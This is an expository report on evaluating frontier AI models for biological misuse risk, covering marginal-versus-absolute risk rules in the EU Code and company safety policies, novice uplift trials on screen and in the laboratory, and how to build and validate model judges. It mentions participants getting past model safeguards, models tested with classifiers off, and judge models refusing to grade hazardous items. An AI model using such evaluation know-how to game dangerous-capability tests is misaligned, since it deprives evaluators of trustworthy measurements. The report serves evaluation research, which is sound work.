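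To count as a safe reference, a model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out or have passed the Code's full risk assessment. The developer must also know enough about the model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Under the Code, developers count as knowing enough about their own models. For another company's model, they need all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights. OpenAI's o3 was already on the market, so OpenAI could use it as a reference without a new assessment if the other conditions held.

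The new model must then meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. Its scores on quick benchmarks of general ability and the specific danger must be at or below the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error". And the developer must know of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially. Developers may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk, but they must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and uncertainty about the reference.

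*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, three sizes of Anthropic's Claude, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe, it can apply that result to the other two, provided they have similar safeguards. This use of the provision is sensible because the models share a developer and much of their design, and the largest gets the full assessment.

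The exemptions mostly remove outside scrutiny. For a similarly safe model, the developer does not have to use independent evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies as similarly safe for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update to the EU's AI Office. It still has to justify the comparison in its original report to that office. Outside evaluators of the new model might have noticed if the reference model was misjudged, but the developer no longer has to involve them.

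The Code partly protects against chains of comparisons. A reference released after the chapter must have completed the full assessment, and a model cleared by comparison may have skipped parts of it. This suggests that a model cleared by comparison should not become the next reference, although the Code does not explicitly rule this out. When developers assess each new reference fully, they must also compare it with fixed risk tiers based on capabilities, which limits drift.

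If a reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or to complete everything it skipped. In the earlier example, the six months for B would begin with the discovery that A was dangerous. For a model on the company's own servers, that is a long time to rely on a discredited conclusion. If the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them, whatever a later assessment finds.

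The Code separately exempts developers from its cybersecurity requirements for any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing such a model. But the downloadable model does not have to be a safe reference, so one reckless open release could remove the security requirements from many weaker closed models, including some that are dangerous.

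### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic used to promise to reduce the absolute risk of its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did, but it dropped that approach in February 2026. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, lets the company argue that its models' risks are lower relative to those that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

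Under the policy, if Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it relies partly on marginal risk to proceed, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

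OpenAI's clause applies to particular safeguards after a particular release by a competitor. Anthropic's covers a wider range of decisions but requires more explanation and more people to agree. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. On balance, GovAI still prefers that a company be honest about its constraints than make promises the company would not keep.

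Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies mainly on capability levels. In a summary of changes to the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) describes explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added another set of levels, called Tracked Capability Levels. The February 2025 version of the framework also said that Google's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it did not set out a procedure for this like OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

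Meta's Frontier AI Framework originally reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If an equally capable model is already available, a new one arguably doesn't meet that test. (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists a July 2025 version of the framework.) OpenAI says Meta's framework influenced its own criteria for which dangers to track, one of which is that the harm must be "net new". But OpenAI defines "net new" by comparison with what people could do without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021, so a harm can still count as net new even if earlier frontier models already made it possible.

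### Which kind of risk should decide?

The argument for judging a model by its marginal risk is that if people can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one does not stop an attacker but does deprive researchers and companies of a useful tool. Anthropic makes a related argument that if careful companies pause development and others don't, the least careful set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research.

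A company making this argument treats other companies' releases as fixed, but those companies may be reasoning the same way. Each can correctly say that its own release changes little, even though together they raise the best available score from 50 to 71. The argument also depends on the existing model being as available as the new one, not just as capable. A closed model's developer can still strengthen its safeguards or withdraw it, so the existence of a dangerous closed model does little to justify releasing equally dangerous weights.

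Supporters of absolute thresholds can point out that the harm an attacker does depends on what the attacker can do, regardless of which company made it possible. A threshold set in advance also gives outsiders something to check, and it doesn't change when a competitor behaves badly. But if only one company respects the threshold, it may give up a useful product without making the world any safer. This objection is weaker when crossing the threshold leads to stronger safeguards instead of a ban, as it usually does for models on a company's own servers. The objection is stronger for open weights, where withholding the model may be the only lasting safeguard.

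Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide to a single release when an equally capable open model already exists, but a poor rule for a long series of releases because it includes no stopping point.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to keep the reference model fixed. If developers had to stay within three points of the original model's 50, the first release, at 53, would pass, but the second, at 56, would fail. Anthropic used a fixed reference when it promised sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. A fixed reference works well for triggering extra scrutiny, but as a limit on releases it would soon be too strict, since 56 is still far from 70. Evaluators also have to rerun the reference model whenever they improve their prompts or tools, because its old score will no longer be comparable, and its developer may have retired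 it by then.

A less rigid option is to move the reference only after a new risk analysis. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any model covered by its published risk analyses. Small improvements therefore add up until the next analysis. The drawbacks are that someone has to decide what "significantly" means, and that a brief analysis could reset the comparison as easily as a thorough one.

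A fixed human baseline does not rise with new models either. For TroubleshootingBench, Wallace and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores. But recruiting experts is slow, a panel of 12 gives only a rough threshold, and people who work without AI are becoming harder to find.

Regular retesting of the reference would catch some misjudged models. OpenAI already reassesses its evaluations as elicitation techniques improve. Retesting takes computing time and specialists' attention, and outsiders often need the developer to provide a helpful-only version. It can also backfire under a purely marginal rule. If new tools raise model A's score from 66 to 74, the rule now allows the release of a model that scores 77. The evaluator should instead treat the new score as a reason to reopen the verdicts on A, B and C.

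Developers can also set both kinds of limit. For example, a developer might release a model only if it scores within three points of the best existing model and no higher than 65, five points below the threshold as a safety margin. In the earlier series, the fifth release would pass at 65 and the sixth would fail at 68. The drawback is that a developer may have to withhold a model that is barely better than one already on the internet, and must commit to a threshold before knowing its own results.

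A developer can at least report both the marginal and the absolute figure, for example that a model scores two points above the best available model and four points below the danger threshold. The marginal figure requires testing competitors' models, and the absolute figure may be awkward to publish. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add relatively little to the risk from other companies' models.

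## Comparing assisted people with the model working alone

Comparing a new model with a reference model leaves out the user. A model may be able to explain how to fix a failed experiment, but someone still has to ask it the right question, recognise a good answer and act on it. Evaluators therefore also run trials in which some people have access to a model and others don't, and compare the results with how the models perform alone.

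### Four groups and their differences

A full trial of this kind gives four scores on the same test: *C* for novices who have only the internet (the controls), *A* for novices who also have models, *E* for experts without models, and *M* for a model working alone.

- *A* − *C* is the uplift for these people, with these models, in the time they had.
- *E* − *C* is what expert training is worth on the test. If it is small, the test is a poor measure of expertise.
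- *A* − *E* shows how close a model brings a novice to an expert.
- *M* − *C* is what a control would gain on average by handing over the question and copying the answer.
- *A* − *M* is what the person adds to the model's work, or loses from it.

*M* is neither a ceiling nor a floor for *A*. A novice who knows no virology should find it hard to improve on a model that outscores virologists, but novices can do things that the test of the model leaves out. They can ask several models, notice a disagreement, look up the disputed point and ask again over several hours, while the model alone may get a single prompt. If the model refuses that prompt, it may score zero, whereas a person would reword it. Assisted people can also score lower than the model alone, because they can ignore or misread good advice. The comparison can't be made for laboratory work, which a language model can't do without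 a robot.

### Eight sets of biology tasks on a screen

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared all four groups. The team came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. Ten participants from outside science and engineering spent two months answering written and multiple-choice questions from six test sets, switching between the two conditions from task to task. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and knew some Python, did the coding and long design tasks in the other two sets, each staying in one condition. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task.

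The assisted participants could use o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models, and Claude Opus 4 became available partway through. Once an hour, they could also ask Gemini Deep Research to search the web and write a report.

Assisted novices did better than controls on seven of the eight sets. The main scores are below in per cent, with a dash where the paper reports none.

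| Test | Internet only | With models | Experts | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 | 41.1 (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3 | 32.5 | 49.2 |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | – | 42.2 | – | 60.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | – | 27.8 | – | 10.7 (average), 21.1 (best) |
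| ABC-Bench, DNA fragment task | 16.7 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | – | – |

Zhang and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) but describe it as 4.16 times the accuracy of the controls, which overstates the uplift. The controls got about 5% of answers right, which is odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, close to the "over 17%" that the paper reports. Accuracy with assistance was therefore about three and a half times that of the controls. The interval converts to accuracies of about 12% to 27%.

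Assisted novices also beat the experts on three of the four test sets with an expert score, all except molecular biology. The comparison favours the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30. It shows that novices with several models and more time can outscore experts working without models. That is still relevant to misuse, since an attacker may have plenty of time.

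*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with the help of AI models, objects that 17% accuracy is still poor and that most of the tasks were too harmless to trigger a model's safeguards. Accuracy was low, but the all-or-nothing scoring explains part of that, since even the experts scored only 22% on the virology test. When Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit on the three all-or-nothing tests, the assisted group's answers were also closer to the key.

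The point about safeguards is harder to answer. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of assisted participants gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. If most questions were harmless, few participants would have met a refusal. The figure also comes from language models that coded the notes participants wrote after each task, and a participant may not have mentioned a refusal. The same models applied the label "LLM refusal" to 22% of the control participants, who had no model to refuse them. Either the models misapplied the label or it means something else, and the published codebook doesn't define it.

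The small number of people is a more basic limit. The same ten people produced all the results on six of the eight sets, and some participants had evaluated language models or written prompts for them before. Only 15 people attempted each of the coding and long design tasks. The scores on the DNA fragment task, 77.8% and 16.7%, are consistent with seven successes among nine assisted people and one among six controls. This large gap would shrink a lot if two people's outcomes had been different. Both groups scored zero on Evasion, another ABC-Bench task.

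### Who graded the longest task

Most of the tests needed no judge, but Long-Form Virology, the 13-hour design task, did. Zhang and colleagues describe its rubric but do not say whether people or a model applied it, so readers can't tell whether a model judge could have introduced errors into the scores.

Zhang and colleagues also scored people on seven criteria and models on ten, because the participants' instructions left out a required part of the last subtask. The participants received the published paper on which the task was based, while the models had to find it. Having the paper probably helped the controls most, because they would have taken longer to find it without a model. This may be why they scored slightly higher than the assisted group, though Zhang and colleagues do not treat that difference as statistically significant.

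Refusals distorted the model-alone score on this task. Each of four models made ten attempts at every subtask, and two of them refused most or all of the prompts. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as zero, whereas *ABC-Bench* (2026), the source of the study's coding tests, excludes refused samples. The choice can reverse a conclusion. If four models would each score 70% when they answered, but two refused everything, their average would be 35% with refusals counted as zero and 70% with refusals excluded. Assisted novices who scored 50% would appear to outperform the models in the first case and to fall well short of them in the second.

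### The realised share

One way to express how much of a model's ability reaches its users is the realised share:

*S* = (*A* − *C*) / (*M* − *C*).

The numerator is the uplift that people got. The denominator is the uplift they would have got, on average, by copying the model's answers. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test,

*S* = (0.413 − 0.104) / (0.411 − 0.104) = 0.309 / 0.307 ≈ 1.01.

The assisted novices thus did about as well as an average model. They did not necessarily copy faithfully, since they could choose among models and may have gained on some questions what they lost on others. The share depends on which model supplies *M*. Wallace and colleagues recorded 49.0% for a helpful-only o3 on this test, perhaps on different questions, and using that figure would lower the share to 0.80.

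The paper gives no control score for the molecular biology test, but the other two scores still put an upper limit on the share. If the controls had scored zero, the share would have been 0.253 / 0.492, or 0.51. Any higher control score makes it smaller, so the novices realised at most about half of what the model could do. The same reasoning gives an upper limit of 0.70 on LAB-Bench. The paper's wording suggests that both model scores come from the best model, which makes the standard stricter than the average used for the pathogen test.

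The share is unreliable when *M* is close to *C*, because a small denominator magnifies any error. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average model scored only 10.7%. If the controls had scored 5%, the share would be 4.0. If they had scored above 10.7%, it would be negative, even though the assisted novices did well in both cases. Evaluators should always report the scores alongside the share.

A share below 1 means users left some of the available performance unused. The participants' notes give some idea of how this happened. About 80% of the assisted participants asked a model directly for the answer, but 83% also tried to verify what it told them, and about half were unsure which of several models to believe. A novice who checks a correct answer against a source they only half understand may reject it. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score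 better.

The share does not measure danger. If controls score 10%, assisted users 20% and the model alone 20%, the share is 1, even though all the scores are low. If the scores are instead 10%, 60% and 90%, the share is only 0.63, but the model is clearly more worrying. A low share also gives little lasting protection, because users can raise it by pasting in the question and accepting the reply. A cautious evaluator therefore looks at *M* as well as *A*, at least for tasks that end with an answer on a screen.

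### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of novices doing the physical work, run by the research nonprofit Active Site. An independent statistician randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial had no expert group and no model working alone, so it estimates only *A* − *C*.

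Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, without protocols, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks served as proxies for making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling DNA into two plasmids (small DNA rings), and producing a harmless virus. A warm-up task tested pipetting, and a fifth task tested measuring RNA. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

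Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The *P* value was 0.759, so the trial gave no evidence that models raised the completion rate.

Results on the separate tasks were more favourable to the models:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
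|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though cell culture came close (*P* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates for cell culture were 79.7% with models and 62.5% without (*P* = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks, so this result is suggestive at best. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the assisted group was ahead on all but the final step of DNA assembly.

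A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that people with AI assistance succeeded at a typical task 1.4 times as often as people without it. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so assistance may have slightly lowered the success rate or substantially raised it. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result.

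The trial was also less sensitive than planned. Its designers had expected 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of assisted participants to complete the core tasks, but so few finished that the chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of completion was about 36%. The trial therefore does not show that models gave novices no help.

### Why the two results differ

Low sensitivity does not explain the whole gap. If the odds ratio of 4.16 from the on-screen study had carried over to the laboratory, the control rate of 6.6% would have become about 23%, or 17 people instead of four. That is 3.4 times the control rate, which is above the upper limit of the trial's 95% interval for this ratio (2.62). The tasks and participants differed, so the calculation is rough, but it suggests the models helped less in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review comparing the two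 studies, draws a similar conclusion.

Part of the reason is that a laboratory procedure links many steps, and doing well on some does not make up for failing another. Based on Hong and colleagues' percentages, about 14 assisted people and nine controls produced the virus. Only four of those assisted people and five of those controls had also assembled both plasmids correctly, so the assisted group's lead in virus production disappeared in the combined result.

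A lack of manual skill may also explain the gap. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video shows how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample sterile. About 40% of the assisted group never uploaded an image to a model. Test questions also come from experts, who include the relevant details and use the right terms, while a novice may not know which details matter. But heavier use of the models didn't predict success in cell culture, so more prompting alone would probably not have closed the gap.

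The models also gave bad advice. In DNA assembly, they often produced wrong sequences or recommended the wrong reagents. Assisted participants submitted their first requests for materials sooner than controls did, but were no more likely to ask for the correct ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026), an analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that the models were frequently wrong, which suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier.

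This matters for forecasting because better language models would change little if poor manual skill were the only problem. But developers can fix wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models advise more accurately. The trial's result is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do with current models. Some procedures also don't require manual skill. In a test reported in *ABC-Bench*, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran a protocol with which a liquid-handling robot assembled DNA.

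On-screen tests could also move closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI reasons that tests built on charts and images selected for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that researchers deal with every day. Such tasks still measure the ability to interpret data, not whether a novice can do the laboratory work.

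### Keeping AI out of the control group

All these estimates of uplift depend on the control group having worked without AI, which has become difficult to arrange because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results.

Zhang and colleagues told their controls to use Google's "Web" tab, which omits AI summaries. They logged every call to the models on the study's own platform but could not see whether anyone used a model elsewhere. Their main reassurance is that most of the people doing the written tasks were hourly staff working on site, who had nothing to gain from a high score. The alternating design could also contaminate the control results, since a participant could learn something from a model in one task and use it in the next while serving as a control.

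Active Site controlled access more tightly. The study supplied its controls with laptops and phones, and firewalls on the devices and the network blocked AI tools, including search summaries. Participants could read discussion forums but not post, and could not use email or messaging. At the end, four of the 76 controls admitted having used AI, two once and two occasionally. Leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Another seven gave no answer. Participants were forbidden to study the tasks at home in the evenings, but nobody could check what they did there.

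Contamination makes uplift look smaller than it is. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the control answers come from people who use models as effectively as the assisted group does. The recorded control score is then (1 − *q*)*C* + *qA*, and the measured uplift shrinks to

(1 − *q*)(*A* − *C*).

Assuming the virology scores of 5.1% and 27.7% are the true ones, the controls would have appeared to score 9.6% if a fifth of their answers had come from models. The measured uplift would fall from 22.6 to 18.1 points, but the ratio between the groups would drop from 5.4 to 2.9. When the control score is very low, a small amount of cheating can halve the reported ratio.

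Participants always know which group they are in, and this can push the estimate the other way. Controls who believe they lack the one useful tool may give up sooner. In the Active Site trial, controls became more convinced over time that models would have helped them, while participants who had models came to think them less helpful.

Even perfect blocking of AI tools doesn't settle what the control group represents. Firewalls do not remove AI-written text from ordinary web pages, and a person barred from every AI tool no longer resembles a typical internet user. An AI-free group is still the right comparison for a threshold like OpenAI's, which is defined relative to the tools available in 2021. A study of marginal risk should instead give the control group the best models already available.

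Reflection made the second kind of comparison in a small trial before releasing Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, novices planned the reconstruction of a virus that could be used as a weapon, with help from either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model. The rubric listed 14 elements a workable plan should contain, and nobody did laboratory work. Citing the small sample and one extreme result, Reflection concluded only that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". But those limitations are reasons to draw no conclusion, because a trial too small to separate the two models is also too small to show that neither one helps. Comparing two assisted groups also cannot measure the help that both receive.

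A trial could estimate both quantities with three groups: one with no AI, one with the best existing model and one with the new model. The main obstacle is cost. Active Site calculated that it needed about 75 people per group to detect an increase from 18.8% to 40.4%. The difference between two good models is likely to be much smaller, so detecting it would take more people.

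## Writing instructions for a model judge

Every score in an uplift trial or a model comparison depends on the person or model that marks the answers. A model judge can mark thousands of answers in an afternoon, but it needs instructions that settle doubtful cases in advance. Those instructions have to cover more when the marking takes more judgement.

### Four kinds of grading task

Some tasks have an exact answer, such as a multiple-choice option or the hidden text in a capture-the-flag challenge. A few lines of code can check it cheaply and give the same result every time, but the code can be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. After researchers fixed such faults and made the software around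 the model less restrictive, the score rose to 95%.

Matching an answer to a reference takes a little more judgement. If the key says "contaminated growth medium" and the model writes "bacteria got into the broth", a text comparison finds no match, but a judge can recognise that the two agree. Marking a long answer against a rubric is harder, because the judge must find several points in a page of text and decide whether each is correct.

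The most difficult task is rating how usable a harmful answer would be, because there is no answer key and the grader has to work out what would happen if someone followed the advice. HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests that evaluators often use, measures something narrower. The RAND study *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) used a version of HarmBench's rubric that gives full marks to a "seemingly helpful response" and accepts code with errors. A top score therefore shows that the model complied, but its answer might not work.

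### When not to use a model judge

*ABC-Bench* recommends full automation where possible, then validated model grading, and human experts only as a last resort. This order makes it practical to test more models and settings, but human experts may come first where accuracy matters more than volume.

A model judge is the wrong choice when code can grade the answers. Its grades also shouldn't be final unless a qualified person has marked a sample of similar answers, because otherwise nobody knows how often it is wrong. Humans should grade complete attack plans, especially if a model's release depends on the ratings. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, recruited 46 technical and 32 operational experts, and at least two of each kind marked every plan.

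### Building the judge

Experts should write the rubric first. Anthropic suggests that it is clear enough if two specialists working separately would reach the same verdict. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, gives an example of good practice. Two people with microbiology PhDs write the rubric, researchers refine it while reading the judge's marks, and two more PhDs check the result and drop the questions on which they disagree. Refining can fit the wording too closely to the answers the researchers read, so the last check should use new answers.

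Experts can also start from a model's draft. For *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, the rubric writers could use a draft from Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sample answers from other models. This saves time, but an expert may overlook whatever the draft left out. Experts can reduce that risk by listing the essential points before they open the draft.

Yes-or-no marks work well when a good answer must contain specific things. A scale with several grades can capture degrees of quality if the rubric explains where each grade begins, but written guidelines often don't explain this. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tested automated graders of search results and found that 16 human-marked examples per topic raised agreement with human assessors by 0.096 to 0.166, on a measure whose maximum is 1. More than half of the gain came from the first four examples,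 one for each grade. An evaluator with little expert time should therefore have experts mark at least one example per grade, and leave those examples out of any later test of the judge.

The evaluator must decide whether to show the judge a reference answer. A reference supplies some of the knowledge the judge lacks, but it can lead the judge to reject a different answer that is equally good. If a failed experiment has three sensible remedies, the rubric should list all three or state that the reference is only an example.

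The judge should not know who wrote the answer. The evaluator can remove model names and standard disclaimers, then shuffle the answers. In the weapons study, the experts did not know whether a model had helped with a plan. Style can still reveal the author, which matters most when the judge and the tested model come from the same family. A judge that compares two answers side by side should see each pair in both orders. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that even MiniMax-M2.7, one of their more accurate judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they reversed the order.

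Evaluators need to decide how to score refusals and empty replies before grading starts. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counted blocked replies and server errors as refusals in one analysis but removed blocked and empty replies from another. The first rule makes a model look safer whenever a server fails, and the second ignores cases where a provider's filter worked. In a capability test, it is better to repeat requests that failed for technical reasons and record refusals separately, so that the evaluator can calculate scores with and without them. An empty reply may only mean that the model ran out of tokens.

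The best judge varies by task. Three different models led on three of the datasets that Yang and colleagues used, so the evaluator should try several on expert-marked answers from the test in question. After choosing one, the evaluator should freeze its version, settings and prompt, and save every raw reply. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with debating judges, the software recorded any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. Because they had not kept the replies, they could not tell how much of the apparent improvement came from the debate. Freezing the version is easiest with open-weight models, because commercial providers may update or retire a model without notice (*LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, 2025).

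### A rubric for a failed loaf

Suppose the question is why a baker's dough has not risen after two hours, when the baker had mixed dried yeast into water just off the boil. A model answers:

"The water was too hot and killed the yeast. Next time, you can let it cool until it feels lukewarm. To check the packet, you can stir a spoonful into warm water with some sugar and look for foam after ten minutes. You could also leave this dough somewhere warm overnight."

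The rubric has four items, worth one mark each:

| Item | Relevant part of the answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Blames the hot water | "too hot and killed the yeast" | 1 |
| Gives a water temperature between 35 and 43 °C | "lukewarm" | 0 |
| Describes a test for live yeast | Sugar, warm water and foam | 1 |
| Does not advise waiting longer | "somewhere warm overnight" | 0 |

The answer gets two marks out of four. The last item helps a judge that knows little about baking, because warming the dough helps if it is rising slowly but not if the yeast is dead. Experts might dispute the second item. If they decide that "lukewarm" is good enough, the answer gets three marks, which changes a fail to a pass if the pass mark is three.

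### RAND's comparison of five methods

Dev and colleagues tested whether more elaborate instructions produce better marks. They compared five methods:

- A single rubric: one request containing the task, the experts' scale and the answer.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules and examples.
- A list of items: the judge marks each item in a separate request, and the software adds up the marks.
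- Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and an algorithm sets their weights.
- DSPy: a software tool searches for the prompt with the lowest error.

The last two used artificial answers for tuning to save the scarce expert-marked ones. The judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku and the full and mini versions of both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Experts had already marked all four datasets. PERSUADE supplied 235 school essays, and HarmBench supplied 596 answers to harmful requests. BioTAQ has 48 answers about designing and making bacteria that secrete superantigens, a type of toxin, and three biologists with doctorates had marked each one. TwistDNA contains logs of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software. Seven models made ten attempts each, and one biologist scored each attempt from 0 to 6. Dev and colleagues used the list of items only on the two biology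 sets and criteria decomposition only on the other two.

They measured normalized mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the judge's score and the experts' score as a share of the scale:

error = (1/*N*) Σ |judge's score − experts' score| / (highest possible score − lowest possible score).

If an expert gives an attempt 4 out of 6 and the judge gives it 3, the error is one sixth, or 16.7%. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the average errors in per cent were:

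| Method | BioTAQ | TwistDNA | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 12.0 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Metaprompting | 12.9 | 13.3 | 43.6 |
| List of items | 14.4 | 8.6 | – |
| Criteria decomposition | – | – | 23.5 |
| DSPy | 12.2 | 18.8 | 46.9 |
| Baseline judge, single rubric | – | 12.9 | 34.6 |
| Non-experts | 18.7 | – | – |

The study's main finding, a 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error against baseline judges, shows the benefit of a stronger judge model, not of simpler instructions. The study credits its single rubric, but both baselines used that rubric too. The 9-point reduction was on TwistDNA, where the baseline was the small GPT-4.1 nano, and the 25-point reduction was on HarmBench, where the baseline was Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading.

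The evidence for simplicity comes from comparing methods, and it is less uniform. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the single rubric was clearly best on TwistDNA and HarmBench, but the differences on BioTAQ were small. With GPT-4.1 mini, DSPy almost matched the single rubric on HarmBench, with an error of 11.6% against 11.4%. Weaker judges did better on BioTAQ when they marked one item at a time, which cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. The single rubric is a sensible default because it is cheap to run and never failed badly with a strong judge, but an evaluator using a small model and a long list of items should also try marking one item at a time.

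Some of the failures may be technical. Four of the five judges had the same average error (18.8%) with DSPy on TwistDNA, and the same standard error when compared with the baseline. Dev and colleagues suggest that the tuning fitted the artificial answers too closely. The identical results might also mean that the judges gave every attempt the same score, or that the software misread their replies.

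Three research assistants who had taken at most introductory biology also marked BioTAQ, for comparison with the GPT-4.1 judge. Each took about four hours, at a cost of $240, while the judge took 16 seconds and cost $0.16. The judge was therefore 1,500 times cheaper, or 400 times cheaper at the rates of an online crowd-work platform. It was also slightly more accurate, but after adjustment for differences between graders, its lead was only 1.5 points and not statistically significant. These costs exclude the expert marks needed to measure the accuracy of both the judge and the assistants.

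The study has other limits. It tested no reasoning models, and four of its five judges came from OpenAI. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the BioTAQ answers, and its mistakes are probably easier to catch than a frontier model's. The HarmBench marks also do not quite fit the judge's rubric. Dev and colleagues added up marks of 0 or 1 from three people, so a score of 1 means that one of the three saw harmful behaviour, whereas the rubric defines it as "minimal help".

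### When the judge lacks the knowledge

A judge that doesn't know a field can miss a wrong reagent in a confident answer. A reference answer should help, but judges don't always follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to mark only by the reference. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. The judges often rejected answers that matched the new reference because the reference contradicted what they had learned in training. Worked examples and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

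Newer judges can do much better. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Size alone did not help, but a reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B remained 85.2% accurate, while the non-reasoning version dropped to 49.3%.

Real answer keys are rarely absurd, so the effect should be smaller with them. It matters most for questions based on unpublished laboratory experience, where the right answer may contradict the textbooks. A judge that grades by the textbook would mark a very capable model's correct answers wrong, and the evaluation would understate the danger. Anthropic advises letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. Those answers can go to an expert, but this doesn't catch a judge's confident mistakes.

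### When the judge refuses to read the answer

Commercial models have safeguards that can stop them from scoring hazardous text. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) used Claude as a judge in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, a report on a Brazilian language model. Claude declined to score two of the six items in a safety category, regardless of the answer. The provider's system returned each refusal as a normal response, not an error, so the software averaged the other four items. Menezes and colleagues then found the same gap in eight of their project's earlier results files. In a trial for *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, up to 70% of judgements on unsafe prompts failed or were blocked.

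In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the answers a judge model declines to mark are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose a judge marks 80 of 100 answers, passes 40 of them, and declines the 20 most hazardous, of which experts would have passed 16. The true score is 56%. Leaving out the unmarked answers gives 50%, and counting them as failures gives 40%. If the danger threshold is 55%, both methods wrongly place the tested model below it.

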